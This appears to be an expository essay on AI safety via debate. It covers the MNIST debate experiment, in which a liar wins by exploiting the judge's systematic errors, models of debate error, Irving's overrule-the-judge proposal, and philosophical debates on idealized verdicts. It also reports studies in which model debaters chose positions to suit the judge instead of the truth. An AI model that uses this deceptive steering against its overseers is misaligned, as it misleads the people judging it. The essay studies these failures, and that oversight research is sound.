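The judge in the addition example could do very little, but it never made a mistake. Real judges make systematic errors, which follow a pattern and so do not average out. The first experiment on debate shows what strong debaters can do with such a judge. Irving and colleagues ran it in 2018, when language models were too weak to debate in words, so their debaters revealed parts of a picture instead. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, each labeled with the correct digit, so the researchers could check each verdict.

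The experiment is old and small, but it comes closer to ideal debate than most later ones. A search program with full access to the judge found the players' moves, so the players did not have to learn to debate. Poor training therefore can't explain a false verdict here, though it might in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues on mathematics problems.

### The game

Before the debates, the researchers trained the judge, a neural network, to name the digit in an image from only six pixels, picked at random from those with ink on them. It named 59.4% of digits correctly. A second judge, trained on four pixels, named 48.2% correctly. Both judges stayed fixed during the debates because training them alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels, which debate is meant to do without.

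Each game had four steps:

1. Both players see the whole image, which the judge does not see.
2. One player, whom the researchers have designated as honest, claims the true digit. The other, the liar, claims a false one.
3. The players take turns revealing one inked pixel each, until the judge has six (or four).
4. The judge scores the two claimed digits, ignoring the other eight, and the higher score wins.

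A player can't lie about a pixel's value but can mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 also has. The honest player then reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge decides on 5.

Each player chose its moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling possible continuations. For each move, the search tried 10,000 continuations and ran the judge on the pixels at the end of each one. A human debater would have a similar advantage if they could rehearse every speech in front of a perfect copy of the judge.

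### How often the truth won

For each image, the liar tried all nine false digits and won if any of them succeeded. In a second version, which was harder for the honest player, the liar did not have to commit to one digit and won if the judge scored any false digit highest. The debate figures below are averaged over games in which the honest player went first and games in which it went second.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
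|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The comparison is reasonably fair, even though the judge alone chooses among ten digits and the judge of a committed debate has the seemingly easier task of choosing between two. The honest player gets credit for an image only if the true digit beats all nine lies.

Commitment helps the honest player because it leaves only one lie to refute. An uncommitted liar can hint at an 8 and switch to a 3 once the honest player's pixels have ruled out the 8, so the same six pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits. If the liar has committed to a digit, the honest player can reveal the pixels that count most against that digit. According to Irving and colleagues, short debates are powerful in theory for the same reason, since a debater who declares an argument in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has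 to cover.

Even when the debaters didn't commit to an answer in advance, three pixels chosen by an honest debater and three chosen by a dishonest one helped the judge more than six random pixels. The researchers' intuition is that an image is more likely to contain convincing pixels for the correct digit than for a wrong one.

### The lies that worked

With six pixels and a liar who had to commit to an answer in advance, the liar still won 11.1% of the time. When the judge worked alone from random pixels, its mistakes had no obvious pattern. In debate, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

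Irving and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is the rule that players may reveal only inked pixels. Most of the strokes of a 5 lie where an 8 also has ink, so almost any pixel the honest player reveals is compatible with an 8. The best evidence against the 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, which the honest player cannot reveal.

The judge probably erred in part because it was trained on random pixels and had not learned to account for a liar choosing three of the six. A judge that accounted for this might have detected that the player claiming an 8 never showed any ink on the lower left, where an 8 has some and a 5 has none.

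Some of the 11.1% may be noise, since the search only approximates optimal play. Counting the liar's best result from nine imperfectly played games also favors the liar, who needs only one lucky game. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. Without averaging, the honest player's figures were 87.7% for six pixels and 83.8% for four, so averaging raised them by only about a point. Noise mostly changes the result of games that are already close, so it might enlarge the cluster on 8 and 9 but is unlikely to have created it.

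Better play would not necessarily remove such errors, because stronger players are better at finding them. The liar only needs the judge to be wrong somewhere the liar can steer the game. Repeating the debate does not help either, because the same judge makes the same mistake again. People also have weak points, such as a tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them.

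If the debaters could choose their own digits, as in the full proposal, both would have a reason to call such a 5 an 8, unless some third digit could beat the 8. The ideal verdict would then be "8", even though the writer wrote a 5. The verdict can therefore only be evidence of the correct digit here, and in these cases it is misleading.

### Debate error

Kovařík and Carey calculate the debate error for questions whose true answer is a number *f*(*w*) between 0 and 1, where *w* is the state of the world. The debate error is |*f*(*w*) − *a*|, the distance between the true answer and the winning answer, *a*. For a digit, one can set the error to 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong.

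The MNIST game inspired their simplest model, in which the judge hears only *N* facts from each side. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly but, like the MNIST judge, treats the facts as if nobody had selected them.

The debate error is zero if the answer depends on at most *N* facts, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help, and nothing the opponent reveals can then change the judge's verdict. With even one more fact, the error can be as large as possible.

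Suppose Eve qualifies for a job only if she meets three requirements. She meets all of them, but the judge initially gives her a 10% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. If each side can present three facts, Alice shows that Eve meets every requirement, and the judge becomes certain that Eve qualifies. If each side can present only two, Alice covers two requirements, Bob says something true but irrelevant, and the judge ends up thinking Eve has a 10% chance of qualifying. The best answer for either debater is then 10%, and the debate error is 0.9.

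Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They describe two more ways for debate to fail:

- **Instability.** If the question is whether the number of true facts on a list is odd, any fact still hidden could reverse the answer. The judge either stays at 50% or swings back and forth until the last fact comes out.
- **Stalling.** Bob reveals that Eve's last employer dismissed her, and Alice has to use a turn to explain that the whole office closed. With enough such distractions, Bob can use up the judge's patience before Alice has made her case.

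Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like different people's answers to a questionnaire. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and each debater presents its strongest facts. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has facts that multiply the odds in her favor by 8, 4 and 3, and Bob has facts that divide them by 4 and 2. With two facts per side, the odds become (8 × 4) / (4 × 2) = 4 to 1, or 80%. All five facts together would give 12 to 1, or about 92%, so the debate error is about 0.12. The error comes only from the facts that weren't presented, and it is zero if those facts balance between the two sides.

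The error can also shrink gradually as the debate gets longer. In another version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature of the world. Later features matter less, because the *i*-th can account for at most 1/2ⁱ of the total possible variation *L* in the answer. After *N* rounds, the debate error is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding √*N* down. The error is therefore at most *L*/8 after nine rounds and *L*/16 after sixteen.

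Under the model, researchers can also detect some errors without knowing the true answer. They can run the debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time. If the judge's final belief differs by δ between the two runs, at least one of the optimal answers is wrong by δ/2 or more. However, a small difference does not mean that the debate worked. In Eve's case with two facts per side, the judge ends at 10% whoever speaks first, and the error is still 0.9. In the six-pixel game with a committed liar, the honest player won 87.4% of the time when it went first and 90.4% when it went second. This three-point gap is far smaller than the liar's 11.1% win rate.

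The judge in this model ignores how the debaters select the facts, and its only other source of error is limited patience. Kovařík and Carey leave more biased judges to future work and suggest modeling them with inaccurate starting probabilities. This bias would not affect the verdict in a debate long enough to reveal every relevant fact, because those facts would determine the answer. It would affect the verdict in a shorter debate, where the judge relies on its starting beliefs about the facts that weren't revealed.

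### Letting one debater overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, proposes changing the rules of debate to allow for a judge who makes systematic errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

In this version, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of the questions the judge might receive, up to a fraction ε of the total, with common questions counting for more. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

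Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's whole case depends on one answer, Bob overrules it and wins, even if the judge was right. Now suppose her case depends on a majority of 21 answers, and the judge correctly answers all 21 in her favor. Bob can overrule ten, but she still wins 11 to 10. With 20 questions, he could have forced a tie.

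Bob's power protects the judge from false claims. Suppose Alice makes a false claim that would win only because of some of the judge's ten wrong answers. Bob can replace all ten with the right answers. Alice then effectively faces a judge without errors, and she loses if debate works with such a judge.

This protection makes true claims harder to establish, because Bob can overrule correct answers too. In the worst case, all ten of the judge's own errors count against Alice, and Bob reverses ten more answers that were correct. Alice then needs a majority of 41 questions. The judge answers 31 of them correctly and Bob reverses ten, which leaves 21 for Alice and 20 against her.

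Irving notes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her claim that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. A correct answer must therefore have an argument that survives such errors, and endorsement after ordinary ideal debate is no longer enough. Some questions have no acceptable answer under this standard, so losing the debate doesn't show that a claim is false. For example, if everything depends on one ruling by the judge, the cases for "yes" and "no" both fail because whoever plays Bob can overrule that ruling.

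The proposal also makes sense only if the verdict is evidence of the correct answer. It limits how many questions the judge gets wrong, but if the judge's answer were correct by definition, ε would have to be zero.

### Robust arguments and repeated mistakes

*How to Avoid Debate*, another recent paper, also requires arguments to be robust. It calls an argument ε-robust if a few wrong answers don't change the result, and argues that a result without this property means little when the answers come from people, who already make mistakes. Its ε is a fraction of the answers used in one particular case, whereas Irving's is a fraction of all possible questions. By the first measure, the majority of 21 is very robust, since it survives changes to ten of its 21 answers, or 48%.

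The paper suggests making a task more robust by rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer of several people. This works well against random slips but less well against systematic errors. If 21 versions of a question all trigger the same mistake, the majority will be wrong, and 21 wrong answers would already break the assumption that the judge errs on only ten questions in 1,000. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a related worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that debate has no good solution to the problem of combining correlated evidence.

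Li and colleagues calculate how much checking a robust argument requires. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, and a simple majority would be enough. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, since 1/6 divided by 2/3 is 1/4. If each paper rests on a similar majority, through three levels, his chance is at least 1/64, so the debaters need many repetitions to catch her reliably. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for answers. The protocol can catch Alice's lies but not the judge's mistakes.

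### Which questions count toward ε

The claim that a judge is wrong on 1% of questions is ambiguous unless we specify which questions and how often each comes up. Irving considers two possibilities.

One option is to measure the judge's accuracy on a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily receive. But trained debaters might steer toward questions that almost never come up in ordinary life. These could all fall within the 1% on which the judge is unreliable, so the judge could be wrong about every question in the debate and still be 99% accurate on ordinary ones. Bob's power to overrule the judge would not fix this, because he could overrule every answer in the debate without exceeding his limit, and Alice would lose whether or not her claim was true.

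The computer engineer Wei Dai makes a similar point in a comment on the proposal. He replaces the judge with an imaginary oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and has Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can overrule every one of them. Alice then has little chance unless she can prove the answer herself. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was.

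The other possibility is to measure ε on the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. This distribution is more relevant to a safety argument, and Buhl and colleagues accordingly assume that human input is reliable enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". Developers can observe these questions by running the trained debaters, but that doesn't reveal how many of the answers are wrong. The distribution also changes as the debaters improve, and rewarding a debater for winning pushes it toward questions on which the judge is wrong in its favor. The MNIST judge's errors were scattered on random pixels but clustered on the pixels that skilled players chose, which shows how much the two distributions can differ.

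In practice, Bob's list of questions to overrule is usually far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether to overrule the answer, then resets Cliff to keep the decisions consistent. The judge also tests Cliff on a sample of questions to check that Cliff doesn't overrule too many. This only works if Cliff can predict which of the judge's answers will matter, which Irving says could be very hard. Irving is also unsure what happens to the guarantee when the debaters have limited computing power.

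### Choosing ε without the right answers

The MNIST researchers could count false verdicts because they had the correct labels. Dai asked how anyone could choose ε for the questions that debate is meant for, where there are often no true answers to compare with the judge's verdicts.

Irving replied that a team with more expertise and more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and developers can then estimate ε from how often the judge disagrees with the team. They would still need to know the distribution of questions, which he concedes is hard. The estimate would also miss any errors the judge and the team share, and systematic errors are the kind they are most likely to share.

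The second option is to increase ε until the system can no longer make progress on its task, then reduce it slightly. Irving says this "isn't amazing", but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way. This method gives the judge as much protection as the task allows, which may be more or less than the judge's errors require. If the judge is wrong on 3% of questions and the system stops being useful once ε passes 2%, the developer will settle just below 2%, and some false claims can still win.

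Another commenter doubted that a single number could describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed. These mistakes may be mostly random, but someone who manipulates people can lead them to make errors in a chosen direction. A judge might therefore answer a question correctly when a neutral person asks it but wrongly after hearing Alice's argument. Then ε would depend on what the debaters say as well as on which questions they reach.

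## Choosing a holiday: a question that depends on the judge's own values

Two people can ask where to go on holiday and get different correct answers, because the answer depends on what each of them values. By contrast, the total of a list is the same whoever adds it up, and a handwritten 5 is still a 5 if the judge reads it as an 8. For a question like the holiday one, it is at least plausible that the correct answer is whatever the judge would endorse after ideal debate.

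### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues describe a debate on the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge could reliably compare any two destinations, the debate could stop after these two answers, as it does for the largest number on the list. Alice would then have to open with the best destination.

This judge can't reliably compare Alaska and Bali, because the judge hasn't thought of some relevant facts. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge first favors Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. Alice can't think of anything that would change the judge's mind again, so she resigns. The judge might have felt ready to decide before hearing about the passport, and again before hearing about expedited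 service, and would have overlooked something both times. The debate therefore continues until a debater gives up, even if the judge feels sure earlier.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also describes other lines the debate could have taken. In one, Alice says Bali is too hot, Bob says the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Others concern jet lag, the cost of the flight and a business call at an awkward hour on the first day. The judge hears none of these arguments, but if Alice is skilled, the fact that she lost on the passport is evidence that none of them would have won her the debate.

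### What the verdict corrects

How long an expedited passport takes does not depend on the judge. "You prefer too hot to too cold" is a claim about the judge, who is the best witness but can still be wrong, perhaps after forgetting how miserable the last heatwave was. It is up to the judge how heavily to weigh the heat against the price of the flight, and it is hard to say what fact the judge could get wrong in deciding that.

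The debate starts from what the judge wants now and corrects mistakes about passports, seasons and prices. The ideal verdict is therefore an idealized preference, meaning what the judge would want without those mistakes. On facts about passports and seasons, the verdict is only evidence of the correct answer, as it was in the list and digit examples. It can plausibly define the correct answer only for how the judge should weigh the options once the facts are settled.

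Even there, the definition can give an odd result. Suppose the judge chooses Bali after an ideal debate and is unhappy there for two weeks. Most people would say that Bali was the wrong choice, but by this definition it was right. A defender could reply that the debate must have left something out, because nobody gave the judge an accurate idea of how the trip would feel. But this reply changes the standard to what the judge would choose with an accurate idea of each trip, which makes the debate only a means of reaching that choice.

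Since the judge should reward justified admissions of ignorance, the ideal verdict can also be that there is no answer. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge can weigh against some advantage of Alaska. If the judge cares about both glaciers and beaches and has no way to weigh one against the other, Alice may well be right.

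### When the judge's opinion has to settle

In the holiday example, the judge favors Bali after two statements, Alaska after three and Bali after four. If a fifth statement would switch the judge back to Alaska and a sixth back to Bali, the debate would fail the requirement that it converge, and the verdict would depend on how many statements the rules happened to allow.

A debate that never settled would be a bigger problem for the holiday than for the list. The list would still have a total. But if the right holiday is by definition the one the judge ends up endorsing, there would be no right holiday unless the judge settled on one.

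Let V(*n*) be the ideal verdict in a debate of *n* statements. The verdict settles if V(*n*) stays the same beyond some length *N*. Asking for the judge's opinion during a single debate, as Irving and colleagues suggest, tests something slightly different, because debaters may choose different arguments when they have four statements than when they have forty. A thorough test would also run the debate at several lengths.

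A judge who always sides with the last speaker would fail this test. If Alice speaks first, she wins every debate with an odd number of statements and Bob wins every debate with an even number, however long they talk. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias. Four language models argued over 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favored the one who spoke second.

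Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for this kind of advantage. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, or hold two debates with the order reversed and let the judge decide who did better overall. The judge could also give one side a head start, as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points. These remedies make the game fair to the debaters, but they don't establish which order of speaking leads to the right holiday. If the judge's verdict defines the right holiday, it is unclear what "right" could mean until someone has chosen an order.

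A settled opinion is also not necessarily well considered. The judge might stop changing their mind because they are tired, or because they have already told their family that they chose Bali.

### From holidays to morals

Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to eat meat. Part of the debate would be about facts, such as what hens can feel, and the debaters could deal with these as they dealt with the passport. The rest would be about how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's enjoyment of dinner.

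The judge has less authority over whether eating meat is wrong than over where to go on holiday. A person who chooses Bali has to live with the choice, but animals bear the consequences of a verdict that eating meat is acceptable. Judges can also disagree. Suppose Ruth concludes after an ideal debate that eating meat is wrong, and Omar concludes after another that it isn't. They seem to contradict each other, which they wouldn't if Ruth had chosen Alaska and Omar Bali, because each would have asked about their own trip. If the ideal verdict defines the correct answer, Ruth can only mean that eating meat is wrong by her standards, and Omar that it is acceptable by his. This implies that they don't disagree, which is hard to believe.

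Irving and colleagues admit that someone could believe debate can settle whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether argument can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". The phrase makes sense only if something other than the verdict makes the sentiments wrong. If the verdict were the standard, a judge whose mind no argument could change would have been right from the start.

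Debate is also difficult to test on moral questions. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) argues that the need for a known answer limits debate's use in contested domains, and that recent studies of debate on ambiguous moral questions have not examined whether the verdicts are justifiable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a partial solution. In an earlier experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a name that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. Researchers could therefore test whether a few steps of debate reduce the name's effect. Such a test can only detect violations of a principle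 that the researchers already accept, so it would not help with the disagreement between Ruth and Omar.

In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, models debating questions with no known answer tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. The researchers first recorded which side of each question a model consistently took. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view, such as a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice, and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The opponent had to argue the other side, but in the full proposal both debaters are free to open with the same answer. If both predict that revenge will win, both can recommend it, and the judge will hear no argument for mercy.

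The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Another possible explanation is that the debaters' views often matched the judge's. The actual judge was also a language model, and the researchers had told it to be objective instead of playing the person they had described to the debaters.

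When another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance, although they were not the more persuasive ones. "The best possible argument" could therefore mean either the highest-quality argument or the most persuasive one. Ideal debate selects for arguments that win, and on a moral question there may be no independent answer we could use to tell when the worse argument won.

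### What people would say without their limitations

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, defines the correct answer by what a person would say with unlimited knowledge and time and no uncorrected biases. Irving and Askell hold that this answer is a meaningful concept even when people cannot currently give it.

Some right answers may also differ between communities. In a trust game, one player hands money to a second, who decides how much to return. In one community, the right thing may be to return at least half. An outsider could learn this by asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return, but not by asking how much most players *do* return. A single judge with unlimited time would therefore still need to know which community's standards the question was about.

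Irving and Askell's definition concerns what people consider good, corrected by reflection. In a footnote, they leave open whether any actions are good in an objective sense that most people today might reject.

They also doubt that the definition gives a definite answer for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a person is a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such being, removing the errors may not leave one definite set of values. Irving and Askell reply that debate doesn't require a rational being inside the judge, because a conversation meant to convince a judge still makes sense when the judge relies on intuition and emotion. This is a good reason to think that debate could be useful in practice, but it doesn't explain what the verdict approximates if the judge has no definite values.

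The paper calls its idealized condition "reflective equilibrium", but philosophers usually mean something more modest by the term. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 as a way to justify rules of reasoning. We give up a rule that leads to a conclusion we can't accept, or a conclusion that breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. John Rawls applied the method to ethics and gave it its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares their moral principles with their considered judgments about particular cases (those made calmly and without a personal stake) and revises both until they fit together.

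Suppose Ruth believes that causing suffering for pleasure is wrong and that her chicken dinner is fine. For Goodman and Rawls, she is out of equilibrium if these beliefs conflict, and she can restore it by changing either one. She doesn't need to know everything or have unlimited time, though new evidence about hens could upset the equilibrium again. Equilibrium in Irving and Askell's sense requires her to first learn everything there is to know about hens. But she could have all that knowledge without her principles fitting her judgments, or the reverse.

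Debate can help Ruth reach equilibrium in the older sense, because an opponent has a reason to point out her inconsistency. But Ruth judges only one question in each debate. She could endorse the principle after one ideal debate and the chicken dinner after another, because the rules don't require the two verdicts to be consistent.

### The ideal observer and coherent extrapolated volition

Two other well-known definitions idealize the person who judges. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that what is right depends on how an ideal observer would react. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives and imagines everything, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. If the observer also knew the moral facts, the theory would be circular, because it would explain what is right by appeal to someone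 who already knew it.

*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can account for real moral disagreement. If Ruth claims that the ideal observer would disapprove of eating meat and Omar claims that it would not, one of them is mistaken. This holds only if all ideal observers would react the same way, since otherwise Ruth and Omar could each be right about a different one.

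Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act on these wishes where they agree.

| | Ideal debate | Ideal observer | Coherent extrapolated volition |
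|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An ordinary person | An imagined observer | Humanity, as it would become |
| What is idealized | The arguments | The observer's knowledge, imagination and impartiality | People's knowledge, thinking and character |
| Who supplies the arguments | Two debaters who want to win | Nobody, since the observer already knows the facts | The people themselves, in a development that the AI predicts |
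| How it handles disagreement | Each judge has their own verdict, unless someone combines them | It assumes that all ideal observers agree | It acts where wishes agree and holds back where they conflict |

HCH falls between these, since it keeps an ordinary person but gives that person an unlimited supply of helpers.

Debate is unusual in leaving the judge unchanged, which has the advantage that the verdict comes from somebody the user can recognize. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with tiny flowing mirrors but cannot explain to the ordinary Carlsmith what is good about them. Carlsmith doesn't know whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. To win a debate, an answer has to convince the judge as they are now, so a recommendation that the judge finds senseless will usually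 lose.

The disadvantage of an ordinary judge is that they may be homesick, angry or prejudiced. Firth defines his ideal observer as free of such traits. In debate, an opponent has to talk the judge out of them, and has no reason to try when another argument would win more easily.

### Why improve the judge's position at all?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about the judge's endorsement. The judge endorses 31 because it is the total of the list, but perhaps Bali is the right holiday because the judge would endorse it.

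In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argues that anyone who takes the second option has trouble explaining why the judge's position needs improving. In his example, charging a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which a charged watch tracks more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if the judge's endorsement makes a holiday the right choice, it is unclear why their verdict after four statements should count for more than their first reaction.

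Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, responds on behalf of people who think that what is good for someone depends on their desires. He first goes through the answers Enoch considers. One is that informed desires give more plausible results than uninformed ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but says that many theories could be built to give the same results, so a theory needs some other reason in its favor. Another is that we already trust our desires more when we can vividly imagine what we are choosing. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume there are independent facts about value and hope to see them more clearly.

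He is less critical of someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. A developer could take this position by adopting the ideal verdict as a standard without claiming that this is what people mean by "right". The developer would still have to persuade others that the new standard is worth adopting.

Sobel thinks Enoch has missed the best answer, which is that information gives a person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have them cleanse their palate between flavors, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. Nobody needs to know in advance which flavor they ought to prefer. The independent facts involved are about how the ice cream tastes. According to Sobel, a desire based on a false idea of an option is not really a desire for that option.

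Sobel's argument explains why the judge should hear about the passport and the heat, and why two unhappy weeks in Bali suggest that something went wrong. However, it supports informing the judge, and a debater can win by convincing the judge without doing that. Bob might describe the beaches so vividly that the judge doesn't think about the rain. Everything he says could be true, and Alice may have no turn left to mention the weather. Sobel's argument would justify the ideal verdict only if winning arguments also gave the judge an accurate idea of both trips.

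Sobel acknowledges that perhaps nobody can have an accurate idea of every option. His example is a first kiss. After trying several possible first kisses, a person can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Likewise, a seasoned traveler can't find out how Bali would feel as a first trip abroad. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel.

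Sobel defends his view only as an account of what is good for a person, and accepts that it is more contentious outside matters of taste. Ruth and Omar could both know exactly what a hen's life is like and still disagree about how much it matters.

*Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, objects more broadly to using people's preferences as the target. It argues that even coherent preferences often lead societies toward dysfunction, because evolution shaped human values for short-term survival and loyalty to a tribe. If so, correcting the judge's factual mistakes would not solve the main problem. A defender of the ideal verdict could answer that most people would disapprove of dysfunction, so a debater could appeal to that disapproval. But if a well-informed judge still preferred the tribe's advantage, the verdict would reflect that preference.

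### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that a person should value what an idealized version of them would value, but thinks it faces several difficulties, including circularity. Somebody has to decide what counts as ideal, which in debate includes the number of statements, the speaking order and the judge's instruction. If we decide using the judge's present opinions, any mistake in them becomes part of the standard. If we use the judge's idealized opinions, we need to know what counts as ideal before we can find them out. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Approval from the people who go through a procedure isn't enough to make it ideal, because brainwashing could win their approval too.

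The same circularity can appear in the judge's instruction. Suppose the correct holiday is defined as the one the judge endorses at the end, and the judge is told to endorse the correct one. If the judge asks which one is correct, the only answer is "whichever you are about to endorse". The instruction therefore has to use a different question, such as "Where would you rather go?" That question works well for a holiday, but someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong doesn't want to know whether they would rather it were allowed.

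Another difficulty is that a person's idealized values may be indeterminate, because the order in which people encounter ideas can affect the values they end up with. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing but would call it an insight after reading it, so it is unclear whether the altruist's idealized self should read it.

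Debate gives a definite answer to this. A debater will use the novel's argument if it wins, and it wins if the opponent can't undo its effect on the judge. Because the judge, the rules and the two answers fix the payoffs in ideal debate, the ideal verdict is better defined than "what I would want if I knew everything". But the verdict depends on the rules, and the choice of rules is still indeterminate. A different limit on the number of statements might leave the judge an altruist, and the theorem about payoffs doesn't determine which limit to prefer.

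Carlsmith suggests that we may be able to tolerate a lot of indeterminacy. Almost no plausible idealized version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake, even if his idealized selves disagree about much else. Similarly, if nearly every reasonable set of debate rules leads the judge to reject a destination, the judge has good reason to avoid it. This helps less with choosing between Alaska and Bali if the verdict depends on the rules.

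Carlsmith's third worry is passivity. A person who treats the idealized verdict as the truth about their values keeps trying to discover what they would choose, when at some point they have to choose. He thinks he could reject his idealized self's values if he learned that this self would be cruel, and he prefers to treat idealized versions of himself as advisors. The judge in a debate at least makes a choice, but a trained system can skip the debate and tell the user its answer. A user who hears "Bali" and still wants Alaska is mistaken if the ideal verdict defines the right holiday, but can turn the verdict down without making a mistake if it is advice.

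### Whose verdict counts

The discussion so far concerns one judge, but AI systems affect many people. LaCroix (2026) observes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is usually described as making AI follow human values, which leaves open whose values to use. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "plural and contested values" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

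Irving and Askell mostly discuss a single person, because they think even that case is hard. They expect people and cultures to still disagree about which actions are good even after ideal reflection. When an answer depends on such a disagreement, they want the AI to recognize this and either choose an action that is reasonable under every view or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but they mention the exception of a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to swerve one way or the other.

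How well this works depends on the decision. A system planning a school's meals could serve vegetables, which neither Ruth nor Omar considers wrong. A system advising a government on whether to ban meat has no such option, because leaving the law alone would side with Omar. The 2025 safety case for debate avoids the problem by excluding value judgments.

Another possibility is to use several judges. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If eleven judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. The theorem assumes that the question has a single correct answer. If each judge's own ideal verdict is correct by definition, a vote can show which view is more common, but it can't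 correct anyone's mistake.

Choosing better judges runs into the same difficulty. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the possibility of finding "superjudges", by analogy with people who are unusually good at forecasting world events. Researchers can recognize a good forecaster by waiting to see what happens. The paper suggests that judges might be selected without known answers, but that researchers would need known answers to check whether the selection worked. Any test of who is good at judging whether eating meat is wrong would probably have to assume part of the answer.

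### Humans as the source of human values

In a post about combining human and AI judgment, Google DeepMind research scientist Sophie Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. This defense of human judgment comes close to treating the judge's verdict as a definition of the correct answer.

A commenter objected that people's answers do not directly reveal their values. People answer differently in different contexts, and may disagree with their own answer when asked whether they stand by it. They might even say that an AI's answer was better than theirs. If people were always accurate about their values, they would have to be right both in giving their first answer and in rejecting it, which would be a paradox.

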